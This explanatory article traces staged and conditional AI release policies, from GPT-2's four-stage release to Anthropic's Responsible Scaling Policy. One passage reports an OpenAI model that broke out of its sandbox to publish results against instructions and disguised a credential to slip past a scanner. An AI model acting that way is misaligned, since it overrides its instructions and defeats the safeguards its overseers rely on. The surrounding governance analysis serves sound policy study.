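# Staged and conditional deployment policies at frontier AI developers

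## What staged and conditional deployment means

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They seldom release a new model to everyone as soon as it is ready. Under *staged release*, a developer makes a model available in steps, by size, function or group of users. Under *conditional deployment*, it uses or releases a model only once a stated condition is met, such as a safeguard passing a test. Staged release goes back to at least 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes. By 2026, OpenAI was placing similar restrictions on training runs.

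Under a staged or conditional deployment policy, a developer slows one activity so that another can go ahead, or while another goes ahead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an example. In August 2026, the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, while it continued smaller runs to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. People disagree about whether such policies are accelerationist, meaning in favour of faster AI development, because the company can appear to be slowing down or still building depending on which runs they look at.

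### One model, from training to the public

Computers train a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, until the model does well on its training tasks. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

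During research, OpenAI trains the model without an internet connection and keeps it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The company says it does this because alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, cannot yet prevent harm on its own. Research is the earliest stage at which a developer can slow down, by stopping a training run, making it smaller, or postponing the next one.

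*Internal deployment* starts when the developer's own staff and systems use the model for real work. At OpenAI, the model then leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk. A developer can also slow down at this stage by keeping the model in the sandbox or letting only a few employees use it.

Outsiders easily overlook this stage, which can be long. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the internal use of OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models may never leave the company. An unreleased model may still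 be writing code for its successor. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that developers increasingly deploy models internally for this kind of work, with limited outside oversight. Delaney and colleagues also expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because release would help their competitors. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this commercial motive from caution.

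External deployment usually begins with a few partners or testers and widens to general release. Most frontier models reach users through an *API* (application programming interface) or an app. Users send requests, and the model runs on the developer's computers, where the weights stay. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that while only a few customers have access, the developer can update the hosted system or shut it down with little disruption if a problem turns up. The developer can slow down before giving the first outsiders access or before general release, and can still withdraw access afterwards.

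### Four things a developer can restrict

"Holding back a model" can refer to quite different restrictions:

- Who gets access. Through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI gives enhanced cybersecurity capabilities to defenders whose identity it has checked, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recounts.
- Which functions work. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that judge requests and model actions, to block help with biological weapons while the rest of the model stays usable.
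- When access opens. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the example of letting registered API users in first and others after successful monitoring, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.
- Whether training continues. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

Developers combine these restrictions. *Trusted access* limits certain functions to vetted users. *Differential access* aims more specifically to give defenders a capability earlier, or more fully, than likely attackers. In cybersecurity, the argument for it is that keeping a model closed helps few defenders and lets the vendor privately decide which ones, while releasing it to everyone makes it easier for attackers to experiment. OpenAI's programme falls between these two options and has grown to include thousands of individual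 defenders and hundreds of teams. Enrolment figures do not show whether the vetting keeps attackers out.

The fourth restriction, on training, differs in kind from the other three, which limit users, functions and dates. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) complain that debates about release conflate two decisions: how capable a system may become, and who may obtain a given capability. The first three restrictions concern the second decision. They leave the developer free to train a more capable system in the meantime, which only a restriction on training can limit.

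### Stages, conditions and pauses

A *stage* is a step in a schedule, and a *condition* is a test that somebody has to pass. A *pause* is a temporary stop to a named activity, such as a release or a training run, while the developer's other work can continue. The three often appear together, and announcements do not always distinguish between them.

Schedules, conditions and pauses end in different ways. A schedule ends on a set date, such as a promised general release in June, whether or not the model has become safer by then. A condition lasts until the model meets it, which may happen immediately or never. A pause may end on a set date or when a condition is met, or the developer may not have said how it will end. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement described two pauses. The pause in reinforcement learning had already ended after two weeks. The largest planned run had no restart date, because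 OpenAI first wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and that the model was aligned.

"Staged release" used to have a fairly exact meaning. For GPT-2, it meant publishing the weights of weaker versions first and looking for problems between releases. Now that developers mostly serve models over an API, the term has no precise definition. It can mean starting with a small group of testers, launching without *fine-tuning* (letting customers train the model further), or setting low limits on use at first. Fortune (2025) explained the near-synonym "staged deployment" as releasing a model in various stages and evaluating it along the way, which fits almost any launch with a trial period. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) used the idea to describe a path towards openness, in which a developer releases research papers first, then an API, and finally the weights.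 A developer that promises "staged release" has therefore promised very little unless it also specifies the steps.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) offers a more exact scale, with six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Listing staged access as a single level is slightly awkward, since a staged release often moves from one level to another.

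People also disagree about what the early stages are for. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. OpenAI defends *iterative deployment*, releasing successive models often so that the developer and society learn from their use, by arguing that no fixed set of tests anticipates every behaviour. Both can be right. A small first group limits how far a failure spreads, but this helps only if somebody is watching that group and the developer can undo the failure. Staging matters most when a new model is much more capable than its predecessor and was poorly tested before release, and it helps little when the model can do hardly anything its predecessor could not.

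An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download. While a developer hosts a model, it can watch for misuse, cut off an account, repair a safeguard or retire the model. Toh and Jain point out that it loses these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safety training, as researchers did with Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A staged plan can include publishing the weights, but only as the last stage for that model, because the developer then has nothing left to withhold and cannot take the weights back, though it can still withhold a bigger model.

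That argument is about order and timing, and it does not show that open weights are a mistake. Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and audit it independently. Toh and Jain think the tradeoff is worthwhile for weak models.

### If-then commitments

A developer can choose its conditions when a problem appears, or it can commit to them beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the second approach in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An *if-then commitment* is a promise that once a model "has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay deployment, development or both if the mitigations would not be ready in time.

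Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a *capability threshold*, which he calls a tripwire: a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a delay. A model crosses it if its advice would give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance (say more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

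Testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is harder than setting the threshold. The decisive experiment would have novices build a real weapon, and since nobody can run it, testers use easier substitutes, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that the dangerous ability is close, before anyone has shown that it is present. He also concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule a capability out completely. OpenAI faced this uncertainty in August 2026, when it slowed work on a model called Astra after finding that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

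Developers put such commitments into *frontier safety frameworks*, published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

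OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, whether or not a threshold has been reached. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed.

The if-then form appeals to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon get safeguards soon, and those who think the danger is remote have to accept little more than some testing. Enforcement is the weak point. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing for large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation and outside auditors to eventually take over. He also described an escape clause that lets a developer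 drop its commitments if a rival that ignores them is close to building a more capable model, so the commitments may not hold under intense competition.

### Five questions about any restriction

Readers can compare these policies by asking the same five questions about each. A small episode illustrates the questions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and had given to some of its staff.

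1. What triggered the restriction? The model did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught. Told to post some results only to Slack, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, as the instructions of the benchmark it was working on required. On another task a scanner blocked a login credential, so the model split the credential in two, disguised the halves and put them back together later.
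2. What slowed? OpenAI paused internal access to this one model.
3. What continued or sped up? Work on the model and its safeguards did. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it.
4. Who decided? OpenAI did, about its own model. It names no committee, regulator or outside tester with a say in the matter.
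5. What would end it? OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, now with the new safeguards running. They caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI restored limited access. It rated the misses as low-severity, including a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out. OpenAI gives no pass mark that it had fixed in advance, so outsiders have to take its word that this was good enough.

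## GPT-2 in 2019: one model released in four sizes

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and said that it would not publish the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage in the same style for a page or more, but it was unreliable. OpenAI needed a few tries to get a good sample, got reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and saw the model write about fires burning under water.

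OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. AI researchers usually shared their trained models, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version, with a paper, and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today." It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped the decision would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss when to publish such models.

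In May, OpenAI revised its position and began to speak of a "staged release" (MIT Technology Review, 2019). The gaps between releases were meant to give people time to examine each model, discuss its implications and see what happened once it was out. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the two largest versions privately with research partners.

| Release | Parameters | Share of full size | What came with it |
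|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's first posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

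The last release followed a schedule and was not triggered by a test result. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. This condition was loose, and OpenAI alone judged whether it was met. By November other developers had released larger models, so withholding the full model would have protected little. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to the plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

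### What OpenAI measured between stages

Irene Solaiman and colleagues reported the findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a technical report that OpenAI published in August and updated in November. Three of the questions it examines are relevant to the release: whether people believed the model's text, whether software could detect that text, and whether anyone was misusing the model.

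Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested the first. In their early survey, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72 percent reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The Cornell team later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

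OpenAI treated the small final gain in credibility, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. The reasoning is sensible as far as it goes, but OpenAI was comparing each version with the one it had already published. Compared with the 355-million-parameter version, the full model gained 0.84 points. A developer that always measures from its own last release can find every step small and still end up releasing a model it would have refused to release in a single step. Credibility is also only part of the worry about spam, where volume and cost matter at least as much.

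OpenAI built a detector by further training an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages in GPT-2's training data. It detected about 95 percent of the generated text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy. To see why, suppose a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector errs on 5 percent of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five of every six flags are false. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, about one in eleven is false. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that fine-tuning a model on new material made detection less accurate. Publishing the detector also let anyone trying to evade it practise against it.

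Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and showed that it could generate propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### The publicity charge and the copies

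Many researchers thought OpenAI was looking for headlines. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarized the largely negative academic reaction, which was that the model was nothing special and hype was the only reason to withhold it. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, called the danger claim clickbait. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also generate fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator* reports his joke and a complaint that OpenAI had sought out journalists and politicians while shutting out academics.

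Zachary Lipton made the most careful version of the publicity charge that February on his blog, Approximately Correct. The big news stories had appeared at the same time as OpenAI's own post, and he thought the company had probably arranged that. He also wrote that OpenAI had a habit of playing up the safety side of immature work. Yet he found it plausible that the staff were sincerely worried. Sincere worry is compatible with publicity, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to release advertises it whether or not it means to. OpenAI's later actions count somewhat against the idea of a pure stunt, which would have needed only the announcement. Over the following months, the company paid for studies, gave outsiders access to the model and then released it for free.

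In June 2026, a commenter in a forum thread that AbuAssar (2026) started about the GPT-2 episode made the same accusation against Anthropic, calling its danger claims for Claude Mythos a "marketing gimmick". The commenter thought caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what convincing machine text would do. Another commenter asked what a company could publish that people would accept as sincere. The thread is thin evidence of what people in general believe, but the question is a good one, because a cynical company would issue the same warning as a sincere one.

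Other critics objected to the damage to open research. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that researchers need published models to check one another's claims and build on them, and that others might copy OpenAI's secrecy. He also thought secrecy was the wrong defence against deception. He argued that restricting access makes sense for destructive weapons, but that a tool for deception loses much of its power once everybody knows about it, as he thought had happened with Photoshop. He wrote that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date.

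Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, defended the company by calling full release "irreversible", according to a report from The Verge that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted. People who worked on AI policy were mostly sympathetic, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

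Lipton had asked what withholding a model achieves if dozens of laboratories could build one like it within months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) to publish his copy on July 1 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He kept it private after talking with OpenAI and others, and explained in an addendum that it was also weaker than the original.

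Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, worked with colleagues to release a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2* (2019), between OpenAI's August stage and its last one. The students had never worked on language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had voted up, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing from Google. On most of the standard datasets, their copy predicted text about as well as the original. They argued that a delay works only if a model is hard to replicate, and that large models were the best tool for spotting machine-written text. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) describes how the dataset gained a new audience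 after chatbots became popular.

So the delay kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, not nine. It showed that a developer could carry out a staged release and that others would also hold back large models, as Grover's developers and the company Hugging Face did. But it could not show that waiting prevented any harm, because people ran the smaller models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not see them, and a lack of known misuse is just as consistent with a model too weak to be worth misusing as with a successful precaution. Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, later concluded that one can be right about a risk and badly wrong about its timing. By the time *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) relayed Clark's reflections, training a GPT-2-class model cost about $20.

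### From downloads to an interface

In June 2020, OpenAI began to offer its new models, including GPT-3, through an API instead of publishing their weights. This fixed the main flaw of the GPT-2 experiment, which was that OpenAI could not see how people used the model. The API was also OpenAI's first commercial product, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted by Slashdot (2020). Since then, OpenAI has had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold its models' weights.

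After two years of this, OpenAI reported that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI was assessing its own business, but the claim fits what happened with GPT-2, where months of study had revealed little about real users. Hosting works only while the weights stay private. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

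### Altman's case for releasing early and often

By 2023 OpenAI had turned this practice into a doctrine, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). Altman uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He makes two arguments that are easy to confuse.

The first argument for releasing each system as it is ready is that developers can learn from each release. Nobody can predict how powerful AI will behave or how people will use it, and most expert predictions have been wrong. A developer that works in secret and then releases something very powerful has one chance to get it right. One that releases a series of weaker systems can correct its mistakes while the consequences are still small, and institutions get time to adapt and pass laws.

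The second argument is about when to build. Altman considers whether AGI arrives soon or late, and whether progress after that is slow or fast. He and many colleagues thought the safest combination was an early arrival followed by slow progress, partly because an early start leaves less of a *compute overhang*, meaning spare computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. He gives this only part of a sentence. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

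1. Chip makers add computing power every year, whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI with it.
2. If the discovery comes late, a great deal of hardware is already standing there. Developers can at once run huge numbers of copies or train a far larger successor, and capabilities jump.
3. If it comes early, the first system needs most of the hardware there is. A much stronger one has to wait for new data centres, which are slow to build and hard to hide.
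4. Building sooner therefore buys a slower climb through the dangerous stretch, when researchers can study powerful systems before overwhelming ones exist.

Scott Alexander criticized the case in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His first objection was that the argument from learning does not support releasing systems quickly. Somebody who believed it would release a system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had adapted to any of them.

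Alexander's main objection was that releases speed up rivals. Defenders of moving fast often say that a careful company should build a lead now so that it can slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. That works only if the lead lasts. Alexander pointed out that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had models comparable to OpenAI's GPT models within months, and that small startups soon matched OpenAI's image generator. The companies had all advanced together, and safety researchers had lost time.

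That record weakens the argument from a lead, but it does not prove that the releases caused competitors to catch up. Lipton had thought that any of dozens of laboratories might take a step like GPT-2 next, and a published paper and a striking demonstration were enough for several groups to replicate it while OpenAI was still withholding the weights. This suggests that withholding weights does little to slow competitors, and that a developer that wanted to avoid a race would also have to keep quiet about its results. Altman had also considered that a release could hold competitors back. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, disclosed in a lawsuit and quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed openly releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3, partly because that would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded."

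An early release may enlarge the stock of chips it was supposed to use up, because a popular product attracts money that buys more chips. The compute argument overlooks this by assuming that the supply of chips grows independently. It also supports, at most, starting to build early, since a developer could use up spare computing power by training models without showing them to anyone. The case for early release must therefore rest on learning alone, and it is a good case when the steps are small and somebody uses the time between them.

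Altman conceded that deployment might end up "accelerating an unsafe race" and said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if it did. He did not say how anyone could tell that this had happened.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) used GPT-2 as an example of too much caution. The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap and had therefore treated a weak model with "outsized caution". It now expected steady progress, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected in public. He said that none of the caution had rested on a sudden leap, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing the lessons was already iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The 2019 announcement supports his first point, since the dangers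 it lists are spam, fake news and impersonation. Brundage worried that OpenAI was coming to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back, and would otherwise "just keep shipping."

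## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: release tied to capability thresholds

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tried to write down its release conditions before it had a model that met them, whereas OpenAI had chosen its conditions for GPT-2 as it went along. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, took effect on September 19, 2023. It was the first document of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times, and little remains of its best-known promise, which was to stop if safeguards fell behind.

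### The 2023 promise to pause

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Chatbots of the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later. Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it.

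Each level came with safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic said that perhaps its most notable commitment was "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet their safety procedures. Anthropic had to stop training if thieves could steal the weights, but it could keep the model and postpone the release if the weights were secure but users could misuse the model. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

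The one exception was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if an actor such as a rogue state were scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

### Hubinger and Campos on whether this was a good pause

Six months before the policy appeared, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In an October 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a pause needs a stated condition for ending it. Under an RSP, a laboratory stops when its model reaches a dangerous capability and resumes once it can show that the model is safe. He also thought this kind of pause was easier to get than the one the letter proposed, because a company that will not stop now may still commit to stopping if a later test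 shows danger, and a government can then make that commitment law.

Simeon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied the same month with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He judged the policy by the standards of risk management in other dangerous industries. A nuclear operator has to estimate the probability of an accident and show that it is below an agreed limit. Anthropic had set no such limit. Its ASL-3 threshold depended on a "substantial" increase in risk, but the company did not specify how large an increase that was or what probability of catastrophe it would accept once its safeguards were running. Campos also disliked the name, because it assumes that scaling will continue and can be responsible. He proposed "voluntary safety commitments", and worried that policymakers would mistake these documents for adequate regulation.

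Hubinger compared RSPs with the pause that campaigners were likely to get, and Campos compared them with what other industries already do, so both could be right about the 2023 text. They disagree more seriously about whether the commitment will last. Hubinger's argument depends on the company keeping its promise when a model reaches the threshold. Campos's complaint about vagueness gives a reason to doubt that it will, because a vague threshold lets the company decide that the model has not reached it.

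### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic replaced the first version in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it turned the commitment into a fuller procedure:

1. Staff check whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one they tested thoroughly. The trigger is a fourfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements.
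2. If it is, they test the model against each capability threshold, trying as hard as a real attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities. They have to make a positive case that the model is far below the threshold. Failing to find danger is not enough.
3. They put the results in a capability report, and other staff and outside experts comment on it.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors.
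5. If the model needs ASL-3, a second report covers the safeguards, and the same two people decide whether these are good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of March 2025 sets out what the company must do if a model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards are in place. Anthropic must first reduce the risk with interim measures, such as blocking answers on one subject or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those are not enough, it must replace the model with a weaker one or, if the danger is theft, delete the weights. If a model still in training looks as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, Anthropic must pause training until that security is in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

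Nobody outside Anthropic had a vote in these decisions, and the chief executive who decided whether a model was too dangerous to release was also responsible for selling it. But the procedure left a written record, which Anthropic used to report its own lapses. In 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the safety margin the policy required. These failures were small, and Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin because, it said, nobody could yet calculate one.

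### Claude Opus 4 and the third safety level

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 crossed it, and called the decision to apply ASL-3 precautionary. But the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that Anthropic could not show to be well below the threshold, so Anthropic had to either apply them or hold the model back.

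The doubt came partly from a trial that Anthropic described in its system card, the safety document it published with the model. Small groups of people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Based on its threat modelling, Anthropic considered an increase of up to 2.8 times acceptable and a fivefold increase clearly dangerous.

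Opus 4 passed narrowly, but the groups were too small for the result to mean much. Both scores had margins of error of 13 percentage points, so the increase for Opus 4 users could have been as small as 1.3 times (50% against 38%) or more than six times (76% against 12%). Writing a plan is also far from building a weapon. Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, but the decision was still clear because its policy required evidence that the model was safe.

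The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had begun work on them while its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not need them, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. To limit misuse, Anthropic ran classifiers that checked conversations in real time and blocked dangerous ones, while slower, more powerful classifiers looked for attempts to evade the first set. Anthropic's researchers had published the method in January 2025 as *Constitutional Classifiers*. In their tests, 86 percent of synthetic attacks succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4 percent against a guarded one, which refused only slightly more harmless requests. The company also paid outsiders to find weaknesses. To prevent theft of the model weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people had to approve access to them and a cap on outgoing traffic that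 would make copying such a large file slow.

Anthropic aimed only to stop *universal jailbreaks*, tricks that unlock detailed answers to most questions in a field, because someone building a weapon needs help with a long chain of steps. It left single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin, and misuse unrelated to these weapons to Opus 4's ordinary training to refuse harmful requests. Users could therefore go on writing software, running long autonomous tasks and asking most questions about biology, and vetted researchers could get exemptions from the classifiers. Sonnet 4 came out on the same day under ASL-2. The threshold changed how Anthropic released Opus 4, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it delayed the release.

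Two earlier edits made ASL-3 easier to satisfy. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it could release Opus 4 without saying what would make a model ASL-4. Eight days before the release, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That is plausible for weapons, but an employee who can steal the weights still poses a risk through the model's other capabilities. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on the day of the release, pointed out that the United States had no binding rules on frontier AI, which left such plans voluntary.

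### The 2026 rewrite

As in biology, the tests stopped giving clear answers about the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests and that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

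Two weeks after that determination, Anthropic published version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has two columns of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second is more demanding and lists what the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The policy no longer includes the earlier rule that a missing safeguard stopped a model.

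Two promises to delay survive in an appendix, and Semafor's short report leaves them out. Both concern only "highly capable" models, a term that Anthropic reserves for those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
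- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These cover a clear lead and a field of careful rivals. They do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation most people worried about AI competition have in mind. They also do not cover a model that could help build a biological weapon but cannot automate research. In both uncovered cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, wording it added in April 2026 after readers asked about this.

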